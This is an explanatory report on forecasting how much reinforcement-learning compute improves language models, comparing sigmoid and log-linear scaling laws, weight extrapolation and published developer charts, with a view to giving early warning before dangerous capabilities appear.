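# Forecasting capability gains from reinforcement-learning compute for early warning

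## What is being forecast, and why does early warning need it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn in two stages. They first learn to predict text, then learn by trial and error, with rewards for successful attempts. The second stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), gives them much of their ability in mathematics, programming and long computer tasks. Forecasting its gains means estimating how much more capable a model will become if its developer uses more computing power on that stage. Developers can use such estimates to plan their budgets and to get early warning of dangerous abilities. If further training may soon enable a model to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, its developer needs to know in time to test for that ability and prepare protections.

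### From predicting text to earning rewards

In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and at every point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or another exam question.

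RL post-training starts from a pretrained model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants, among other things.

Suppose a model is being trained on a mathematics question whose answer is 204. The model writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it draws each token at random from its own probabilities. A short program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is 204 and 0 otherwise. If four attempts match, the average reward is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, about 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The training step then makes the tokens of the correct attempts a little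 more probable and the tokens of the wrong ones a little less probable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran their mathematics experiments on batches of 48 problems with 16 attempts at each.

In this loop, the model learns from the difference between its own better and worse attempts, without seeing a worked solution. Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that if all 16 attempts at a problem pass, each scores exactly the average and the problem drops out of the update. The same happens if all 16 fail. The model therefore learns only from problems it already solves some of the time, so the gains from RL depend on the base model and the choice of tasks.

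The check against 204 is a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program computes automatically. In coding, this is usually done with a unit test, a small program that runs the model's code and checks the output. An environment is a set of tasks, together with the tools the model may use and the rule for scoring its answers. The recipe is everything the engineers decide about the algorithm, including the exact loss function, how many problems go into a batch, which problems to filter out, and the numerical precision of the calculations.

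RL compute is the computation that a developer uses for an RL run. Many papers measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours for the RL training of its R1-Zero model, according to figures that Khatri and colleagues cite. That is equivalent to a thousand chips running for a little over four days, and it was 3.75% as much computation as DeepSeek had used for pretraining. GPU-hours are convenient but imprecise, because a newer chip does more work in an hour than an older one. A more precise measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps.

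RL budgets have grown quickly from that small base. Khatri and colleagues put the increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models at more than tenfold. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from RL.

### What a scaling law is

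A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to small training runs in order to predict the result of a large one. In pretraining, the standard example, researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each one's loss on held-out text, and calculate how much compute each run used. Wolfe gives the standard approximation, C = 6 × N × D, where C is the compute in operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from adding the roughly 2N operations needed to process each token to the roughly 4N needed for the backward calculation that adjusts the parameters.

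When researchers plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, which means that loss roughly follows a power law, L = a / C^p, where L is loss and C is compute. If p were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting amount. Researchers forecast the loss at higher compute by extending the line. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported such trends in 2020, and according to Wolfe, the trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude.

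The 2020 work implied that a developer with a larger budget should put most of it into a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in proportion, which meant that developers who followed the earlier advice had been training their models on too little text. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) that both groups fitted curves to runs they had already made and did not test the predictions at a larger scale. Researchers at DeepSeek later ran such tests. Only a successful prediction of a new run counts as evidence that a forecast works, however closely the curve fits past runs.

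RL departs from this model case in three respects, and each makes forecasting harder.

RL researchers usually plot the pass rate, the share of attempts that earn the reward. Because this score cannot exceed 100%, a straight line cannot describe it indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises and then flattens towards a ceiling. *How to scale RL* (2025), an Interconnects newsletter essay on their study, argues that accuracy on a set of RL problems is a far more bounded measure than the prediction of text, and that the curves are more useful for choosing between designs than for showing anything fundamental about models.

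In RL, the model also generates its own training data, so each update changes the attempts used for the next one, whereas pretraining text stays the same however good the model becomes. The question with the answer 204 was informative while the model solved it four times in 16. Once the model solves it every time, the question contributes nothing, and progress depends on whether the model is starting to solve harder ones. Zheng and colleagues give this changing data as a reason why RL may follow different scaling laws from pretraining. They add that designers often set rewards by rule of thumb, so the average score may not rise smoothly even when the model is improving steadily. Their own experiments used game-playing agents rather than language models. In two games, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons of agents extrapolated well, but the raw score did not. They also argue against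 expecting a scaling law in every environment.

Finally, RL "lacks a clear standard", as Khatri and colleagues put it, whereas pretraining has settled on methods that behave predictably as compute grows. A published RL curve therefore reflects one group's choices, and a developer that makes different choices cannot assume its own results will follow the same curve.

### Why a safety test needs a forecast

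Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities at intervals, so a model still in training could reach a dangerous level between tests. Google DeepMind (2024) proposed "early warning evaluations", which would raise an alert before a model reached that level, and planned to run them often enough to give such notice. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Such an alert is a forecast, even if no one has drawn a curve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an earlier version explained neither the safety buffer behind these alerts nor what determined how often the tests would run.

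Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a full report on the risks of its models only every three to six months. The company adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model already in use internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy therefore allows a model to be used internally before the public analysis of it appears.

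Protections also take time to build. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on February 19, 2026 of building an internal method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The method had to find them at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic reached the goal on October 6, more than seven months later, though almost three months ahead of schedule. In late November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

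A hypothetical example shows how the delays combine. A score of 60 on some test marks the danger level, and a model scores 48 today. Each doubling of its RL compute adds four points, and the developer doubles the total every month, so the model will reach 60 in three months. If the necessary protections take seven months to build, the developer should have started when the score was 32. Today's score is accurate and, on its own, reassuring. The three-month estimate depends on a forecast that each doubling will add four points.

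More frequent testing is an alternative that shortens the time during which a model can cross the line unnoticed. Google already checks for material changes in capability when a post-training run finishes, and a developer could test every few days during the run. But testing more often doesn't shorten the seven months, so a developer that relies on it alone must be ready to stop training, or hold the model back, for as long as the protections take.

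### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

A forecast of gains from RL can cover the rest of a run already under way, the next run with the same recipe, or the next generation of models. Evidence that one of these is predictable is not evidence that the others are, because different things change in each.

Within a single run, almost nothing changes except the amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues state their equation for a "fixed model and training data" and test it by fitting a curve to the early part of a run and comparing it with the rest. Even under these favorable conditions, forecasts may be reliable only a short way ahead. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more on coding and planning tasks. A developer can use this sort of forecast to decide whether to schedule a test before the run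 ends.

A developer may keep the same recipe for the next run but change the base model or the training tasks. Interconnects describes the usual practice: do a little RL on a few candidate base models, learn the typical shape of the curve, and use it to predict the big run's final performance. But the curve can change with the base model. In a result that Interconnects quotes from Khatri and colleagues, a larger model overtook the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the RL compute, and continued towards a much higher ceiling. Even a perfect forecast for the smaller model would not have predicted that ceiling. The essay also notes that the study left open how different training data would affect the trend and how to choose a base model.

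The base model, recipe, environments and rewards may all change at once between model generations. Pretraining loss helps somewhat with forecasting across these changes. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower loss scored higher after a given amount of RL, and the relationship became more regular as the amount of RL grew. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists post-training methods, data choices and the passage of time among the factors that make the link between pretraining compute and final performance less clear. For example, a forecaster who looked only at the pretraining loss of GPT-4o and o3 would have wrongly expected the two models to have similar ability.

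The trend in loss may not hold from one generation of models to the next either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. Their loss, expressed as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the base models of 2026, and no curve fitted to an earlier RL run could have corrected the mistake, however good the fit.

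## How well does the start of a training run predict the rest?

Forecasting the rest of a run already under way should be the easiest case, because only the compute changes. Khatri and colleagues tested such forecasts in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores stayed close to the curves fitted to the earlier ones. But most of these forecasts started when the model had already made about nine-tenths of its expected gains, and forecasts from an earlier point look much less certain.

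### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe a run with one equation:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute spent so far, and R(C) is the share of answers the model gets right at that point. R0 is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows without bound. A − R0 is therefore the total gain available from that model, those tasks and that recipe, and the rest of the formula gives the share of that gain the run has achieved so far.

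Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of the gain. B controls how quickly the run passes through the middle of the curve. Going from 10% of the gain to 90% takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times as much if B is 1 and nine times as much if B is 2.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with B equal to 1 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. At 4,000 hours it scores 0.455, halfway to the ceiling. At 8,000 hours it has made two-thirds of the possible gain and scores about 0.507. It reaches 0.548 at 16,000 hours and 0.598 at 100,000. The doubling from 4,000 to 8,000 hours adds 5.2 percentage points, the next adds 4.1, and the one from 32,000 to 64,000 adds only 1.6. This curve is S-shaped only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and on a linear scale it flattens from the start.

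Most of the real curves were steeper. The standard run of ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues built from their best design choices, had a ceiling of 0.610, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. When they trained one model on mathematics and coding together, B was 2.05 for the mathematics score and 1.09 for the coding score. Reaching 90% of the gain therefore took about 8.5 times as much compute as reaching 10% in mathematics, and about 56 times as much in coding. A forecaster who expected the coding curve to have the same shape as the mathematics curve would have predicted that coding would level off far too soon.

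### Fitting the curve

In their main experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems at random and never trained the model on them. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer each of these problems 16 times and recorded the average pass rate, called the held-out validation score.

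This score is convenient to forecast because each point is based on 16,000 answers, so sampling adds a standard error of at most about 0.4 percentage points. On AIME, a competition exam with 30 problems, sampling 32 answers per problem would leave a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, enough to hide the gain from a late doubling of compute.

Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. In most runs this was about one pass through the training problems, during which the score rose quickly and almost in a straight line before it began to follow the sigmoid. They chose the cutoff by trial, finding that an earlier one let in noise and a later one left too few points. Even the 100,000-GPU-hour run produced only about 75 points.

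They had trouble fitting A, B and Cmid all at once, so they searched a grid of values for the ceiling A and the midpoint Cmid. They paired every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. This search cannot return a ceiling above 0.80. The limit did not matter here, because the longest run leveled off near 0.65, but a developer who used the same range for a stronger model would exclude the most worrying forecasts before fitting the curve.

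Pretraining researchers normally use a power law, which for a pass rate takes the form R = A − D / C^B, with D a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried this on the 100,000-hour run. Fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours instead, the ceiling dropped to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late data, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and by then there is little left to forecast.

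When C is much larger than Cmid, the sigmoid reduces to the same power law, with D equal to (A − R0) × Cmid^B, so the two forms agree at the top of the curve and disagree lower down. In a power law, each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, but in a real run the gains per doubling first grow and then hold steady for a while. A power law can fit that steady middle stretch only by flattening very slowly, which raises its ceiling.

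The sigmoid fit also changed little when Khatri and colleagues moved the start of the fitting window. With data up to 50,000 hours, the ceiling was 0.645 whether the window started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 hours, and B stayed between 1.67 and 1.70. When they used all 100,000 hours, the ceiling was 0.655 and B was 1.56.

To see how much the ceiling varies by chance, they trained three separate models with the same recipe. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as a margin of error. Three runs are a small sample, and the margin describes how much repeated runs differ, not how far a forecast misses. It also doesn't account for the dependence between points on the curve. In pretraining, each point on a scaling curve usually comes from a separate model, but here all the points come from one model at successive moments. An accident early in the run therefore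 affects every later point, and 75 such points carry less information than 75 independent ones.

### The extrapolation tests

In the longest test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a larger batch of 2,048 attempts per step. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. They also trained Scout, a larger model from Meta with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They fitted its curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to about 45,000. In a third group of tests, they ran the standard recipe, and versions of it with one design choice reversed, for 16,000 GPU-hours each and fitted the curves to the first 8,000. In all of these tests, the later points lay close to the extended curve. The extrapolation factor (the compute at the end of the test divided by the largest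 compute used in the fit) was between two and three.

The fits in the paper usually used half of the compute to predict the rest, though for Scout they used a little over a third. Interconnects gives a more impressive account, in which the fits used only a quarter.

The fitted parameters make it possible to work out how much of the climb was left when each forecast began.

| Run | Fitted to (GPU-hours) | Followed to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain made by end of fit | Share made by end of test |
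|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8B, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | about 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

For the 100,000-hour run, the curve implied that the second half would add less than 5% of the total gain. That is a rise of 1.6 points if the model started from 0.30, or about three if it started from zero. Predicting no change from the score at 50,000 hours would have been almost as accurate as using the curve. The largest rise to be predicted in the table was Scout's, which could not have been more than six points.

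This makes the tests weaker evidence than a run of 100,000 GPU-hours might suggest, but they do show that the run leveled off instead of continuing to climb as the power law implied. If the danger level on some test had been 0.75, a safety team could have concluded at the halfway point that more of the same training was unlikely to reach it.

One of the other runs was probably a harder test. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the curve's midpoint shifted later, to 11,272 hours, and its ceiling rose to 0.645. They report that a fit to the first half of this run also predicted the rest correctly. Their large runs were at least 30,000 hours long. If this one lasted 30,000 hours, the model had made about 63% of its gain when the forecast began and 86% by the end, so the fit had to predict a substantial further gain. More tests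 of this kind would be more useful than doubling the compute of the largest run again.

The forecasts also give little notice in calendar time. On 80 chips, the number that Khatri and colleagues give for a single run, 50,000 GPU-hours takes about 26 days. On 8,000 chips it takes a little over six hours. Frontier developers use larger clusters but also do larger runs, so neither figure applies directly to them. Still, a forecast made halfway through a run can give no more notice than the second half lasts. That much notice is enough to schedule a test, but far too little to build protections that take seven months.

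The tested range has not grown since. Khatri and colleagues still give about 100,000 GPU-hours as the scale of their predictions in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Runs that break down

Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for stable recipes, and many of the recipes they tried were unstable. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Versions with a single improvement lasted 5,000 to 7,000 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's recipe lasted about 6,000. The usual sign of instability was that the model's answers grew too long. The system cuts off any answer that passes the length limit, which leaves fewer usable attempts in each batch. At the standard batch size, once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, the score typically fell and did not recover unless the engineers intervened. With ScaleRL on the same model, the share of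 answers cut off stayed below 5% for more than 90% of the training.

A sigmoid only rises, so it cannot represent a collapse. One fitted to the first 3,000 hours of the starting recipe would have forecast further gains just before the run failed. For early warning, an overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate, but engineers may then repair the run. With one unstable loss function, Khatri and colleagues rescued their 8-billion-parameter models by restarting from a saved copy, though this failed on Scout. After a repair, the earlier forecast may be roughly right again or may no longer apply, and the curve can't show which. A forecaster therefore needs to track the share of cut-off answers as well as the score.

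Whether a recipe is stable also depends on how hard the problems are. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids to RL runs on three other base models, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. Training on problems that the base model already solved 30% to 60% of the time went best with two extra terms in the loss, one that keeps the model's choices varied and one that keeps it close to its starting point. The same terms made training unstable on problems it solved at most about 6% of the time. A developer who moves to harder tasks for further gains may therefore lose the stability that made the earlier forecasts work.

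Cheng and colleagues found that the early curve can also fail to predict later scores when the training set is small. The validation score kept improving with more compute when they trained on 6,000 problems, but with only 500 it eventually fell during long training because the model overfit those problems.

Before fitting their smooth curves, they kept only the points at which a run set a new record, so a later decline could not lower the curve. This suited their purpose of finding the best settings for a given budget, but it makes the curves poor evidence about how often a run departs from its forecast.

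### Starting the forecast earlier

Early warning would benefit most from a forecast made while the score is still climbing, but curve fitting is much less helpful at that stage. Suppose the illustrative curve, with its ceiling of 0.61, is compared with a second curve that also starts at 0.30 but has a ceiling of 0.80, a B of 0.81 and a midpoint of 10,800 GPU-hours. Between 1,500 and 4,000 hours the two curves are never more than about 0.002 apart, which is too little to distinguish given the noise in the measurements. They reach 0.548 and 0.589 at 16,000 hours, and 0.598 and 0.729 at 100,000 hours. If the danger level were 0.70, the first curve would never reach it and the second would pass it during the run, but a forecaster at 4,000 hours could not tell which curve the run was following.

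Khatri and colleagues found a steady ceiling of 0.645 when they moved the start of the window between 0 and 5,000 hours, but every window in that check ended at 50,000 hours or later. The result shows that the early points made little difference once the late ones were available, but not how early a forecast can begin. Testing that would require holding the start fixed and moving the end back to 25,000 hours, then 10,000, then 5,000, to see when the ceiling starts to change.

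*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* offers the closest independent check, and its fitted ceilings do shift. The researchers trained a different base model, Qwen3-14B, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the first 200 steps well. Which of them better forecast the later steps depended on the run and the benchmark.

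Several of the fitted ceilings could not have been forecasts. In the mathematics-only run, the model scored about 35% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at step 200. The best-fitting sigmoid had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed, and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For the same run's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the fitted ceiling was also 100%, with a midpoint of 4,170 GPU-hours, close to the end of the data.

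The fitted ceiling depended even on the unit used to measure compute. In the run that included coding problems, the model scored 36.7% on LiveCodeBench at step 200. Fits to the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% with compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute in training steps, leaving room for further gains of 11.8 and 1.3 points respectively. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* warns against reading the ceilings as long-run limits.

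*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* has the same difficulty. Most of its RL runs covered only the early part of the curve, before any leveling off, so it uses the score at a chosen amount of compute and the local slope, the gain for each tenfold increase in compute. A safety team could do the same. The ceiling is hard to forecast from the early part of a run, but the illustrative curve and its rival have similar slopes at 4,000 hours, and a forecast for 8,000 hours is off by only about 1.3 points whichever curve is correct.

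*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied the same sigmoid to theorem proving, with more encouraging results. It did vary the end of the fitting window, and the fit remained stable without the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when half of the points were dropped at random. However, removing the last 30% tests extrapolation by a factor of only about 1.4. The curve was also fitted to the cumulative solve rate, the share of training problems that the model has solved at least once so far, which is smoother than a pass rate because it can never fall. The paper treats the fitted ceiling as an additional measure, not a replacement for long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

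### Predicting the model instead of its score

Several groups have instead tried to extrapolate the model's parameters, or weights. This would be attractive for safety testing because a predicted set of weights is a complete model, which a developer could in principle test for dangerous capabilities before the real model exists, whereas a score curve forecasts only the score it plots.

The method depends on training being nearly linear. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in 13 setups that most weights move in nearly a straight line as RL proceeds, as do the log-probabilities the model gives to particular tokens. They attribute this to noise in the reward. Because the model gets credit or blame for a whole answer at once, the accidental effects of individual steps largely cancel out, and training keeps pushing in the direction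 that successful answers have most in common.

Wang and colleagues predicted later models by extending the line between two saved copies from earlier in training. When they used the copies from steps 0 and 300, the predicted models improved on AIME problems up to about step 900 and got worse after that. Small errors in the slope grow with distance, so a line that is accurate over a few hundred steps eventually produces a damaged model.

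Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. For each block of weights, they found the single direction that accounted for most of the change in the early steps, discarded the rest as noise, and extended the movement along that direction to predict the final model. They tested this on three Qwen models, each trained for 500 steps on mathematics problems. From the first 75 steps, the predicted 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.6%, against 71.5% for the one they actually trained, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.6% against 85.5%. From the first 100 steps, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.4% against 88.5%. The full runs were five to nearly seven times as long as the portions used for prediction, a much larger extrapolation than in the score-curve tests.

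The choice of 75 or 100 steps matters, though, and a forecaster would have to make it before seeing the later scores. Wei and colleagues also tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps on every model. Even with the worst window, the prediction for step 500 was only 1.1 points too low for the smallest model, 1.8 for the middle one and 3.8 for the largest. Predictions further ahead can fail completely. With a 50-step window, the predicted 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.7% at step 500, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the 73.9% it had before any RL.

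Such a failure could do real harm in a safety test because a damaged model would appear harmless. More data does not reliably fix the problem. Extending the window to 125 steps raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score at step 1,000 to 85.6% but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 78.3% to 50.9%. Wei and colleagues suggest tracking how far the main direction drifts during training and choosing the window accordingly.

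## Do the gains level off or continue with each doubling of compute?

Scores leveled off in the long runs by Khatri and colleagues, but the charts that AI companies have published look more like straight lines, with each doubling of RL compute adding about the same number of points. This matters for safety testing because scores that keep rising in a straight line will eventually cross any danger level on the test, while scores that level off may never reach it. The two patterns can look almost identical for most of a run.

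### The log-linear law

The equation for the straight line is

R(C) = R0 + b × log2(C / Cref)

R0 is again the score before RL, b is the gain from each doubling of compute, and Cref is the compute at which the line passes through R0. The line gives scores below R0 when compute is less than Cref, and scores above 100% when compute is large enough, so it can describe only the range in between.

The illustrative curve from the previous section starts at 0.30, has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its midpoint at 4,000 GPU-hours. Suppose a forecaster knows only its values at 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours and draws a line through them. That line has b = 0.041 and Cref = 250 GPU-hours.

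| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid | Line | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0 |
| 32,000 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 1.4 |
| 64,000 | 0.592 | 0.631 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.598 | 0.657 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.609 | 0.795 | 18.6 |

Between 8,000 and 16,000 hours, the line and the sigmoid never differ by more than 0.2 points. At 32,000 hours they differ by 1.4 points. A validation set as large as the one Khatri and colleagues used could detect that gap, but the gap is smaller than the sampling error on AIME. If the danger level is 0.70, the line reaches it at about 205,000 hours and the sigmoid never does. A team that stops at 16,000 hours cannot tell whether this model and recipe would reach the danger level with about 13 times as much compute or never reach it.

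The line can predict too little gain, so it is not always the more cautious forecast. A sigmoid's gain per doubling is proportional to q × (1 − q), where q is the share of the total gain already made. This is greatest at the midpoint and falls to about a third of its peak when q is 0.9. A line fitted early in the run is therefore too shallow, while one fitted late is too steep. For example, a line through the illustrative curve at 500 and 1,000 hours gives 0.445 at 8,000 hours, which is six points too low.

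Some researchers use the line without denying that a ceiling exists. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* explicitly treats it as a first-order approximation to the sigmoid. Used this way, the line describes the current rate of progress but not how long that rate will last.

### The charts that developers published

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) showed two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used in RL training and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both had a logarithmic compute axis with no numbers. OpenAI wrote that performance improved smoothly but did not give an equation or say how much compute any point represented.

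The Oxford philosopher Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), worked out the scale from the charts and from a later version that showed relative amounts of compute. On the training chart, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute, or about five percentage points per doubling. Ord interpreted the roughly straight line as the middle of a larger S-curve.

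When OpenAI (2025) released o3 the following April, it reported still seeing clear gains after increasing both training compute and reasoning during use by another order of magnitude. Because both increased together, that report alone doesn't show how much the extra training contributed.

OpenAI's launch video included a chart of the training gains. By Ord's reading, it covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88%. That is 4.7 points per doubling, close to the earlier figure. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured, according to *How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI inferred that it was RL compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

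The straight line in the OpenAI chart is surprisingly long. With the B of 1.92 that Khatri and colleagues found in their standard run, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with about ten times as much compute. A single sigmoid running from 0% to 100% would need a B of about 0.33 to match the chart. One possible reason for the difference is that o1 and o3 are separate models. A series of runs can form a straight line even if each one levels off, as long as each new run has a higher ceiling. But the o1 part of the chart alone covers a thousandfold increase in compute, so this cannot be the whole explanation unless OpenAI also combined several runs there.

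Another possibility is that the problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. The score on each group follows a sigmoid from 0% to 100% with a B of 1.92, and the midpoints are at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. The average score is 17% at 1,000 hours, 50% at 10,000 and 83% at 100,000, almost a perfect straight line. But the next tenfold increase adds only 17 points, and the one after that adds less than half a point, because the test has no harder problems left. A forecaster could not predict this slowdown from the first three scores alone.

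The charts in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) measure RL compute in training steps. They show log-linear growth in pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and in pass@16, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Both scores come from the training data, so they may partly reflect problems the model has learned to answer through repeated practice. A separate chart shows accuracy rising on tasks left out of training. Meta calls that improvement smooth and predictable, but applies the term "log-linear" only to the training scores.

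Counting steps also hides changes in compute per step, which rises when the model writes longer answers. In the Qwen3-14B runs described in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, GPU-hours per step rose as the answers lengthened. In the mathematics-only run, the fitted AIME 2024 score rose 5.4 points with each doubling of steps but only 3.9 with each doubling of GPU-hours. The trend was roughly straight against the logarithm of either measure because the two logarithms rose almost in proportion.

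Muse Spark's training steps may not all have used the same amount of compute. Meta penalized long reasoning during training, and on some tests the model's reasoning grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew again. Compute per step therefore probably rose, fell and rose again, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps could bend when plotted against compute.

These announcements are good evidence that more RL compute kept helping over the range shown. But none of them reports a forecast that the company made partway through training and then checked, so they don't test whether a line fitted to the first half of the results would have predicted the second half.

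### Fitting both laws to the same runs

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* does include such a test, forecasting from step 200 to step 350 for both the mathematics-only run and the run with added coding problems. The researchers tracked three mathematics benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, and ACPBench, which tests reasoning about actions and plans.

For the average of the five benchmarks, both laws had an R-squared (the share of the variation in the scores that a fitted curve accounts for) above 0.99 over the first 200 steps. With further training, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line than the run with coding problems did. The run with coding problems leveled off, and the line overestimated its average score by a growing margin.

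The law that fit the early scores better did not reliably track the later scores better. On ACPBench in the run with coding problems, the line had an early R-squared of 0.934 against the sigmoid's 0.926, but the sigmoid tracked the later scores better. Even where the law with the better early fit also did better later, the R-squared values were very close, such as 0.982 for the line and 0.981 for the sigmoid on AIME 2024 in the mathematics-only run.

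The R-squared of 0.99 also overstates how regular the individual benchmarks were. Averaging five scores cancels some of their noise, and no single benchmark reached 0.99. On LiveCodeBench in the mathematics-only run, R-squared was 0.881 for the sigmoid and 0.845 for the line. A safety team usually cares about one particular ability, so the lower figures better indicate how regular its data will be.

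The test used one base model and one run for each mix of problems, so the leveling off could be a lasting effect of adding coding problems or an accident of that run. Still, both laws fit both runs almost perfectly at first, and the runs then followed different laws.

### Why both laws fit

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also gives a theoretical reason for the ambiguity. In its simplified account, a model answers a problem by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. For a programming problem, it might compare every pair of numbers in a list or sort the list first. The researchers assume that after a certain point in training the model no longer gets better at carrying out strategies, so only p, the probability that it chooses a strategy that works, still changes.

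With a single training problem, p then grows at a rate proportional to [p × (1 − p)]². One factor of p × (1 − p) comes from the reward, which gives the model little to learn from when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The other comes from how the model turns its parameters into probabilities, since the same adjustment moves a probability of 0.5 much further than one of 0.99. Growth is fastest at p = 0.5, almost eight times slower at 0.9, and more than 600 times slower at 0.99.

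The researchers proved that a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute are both approximations to the exact solution over a limited range. The largest possible error shrinks roughly with the square of the range of p that the data cover, so halving the range cuts that maximum to about a quarter. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and a sigmoid has an extra adjustable parameter to match a slight bend.

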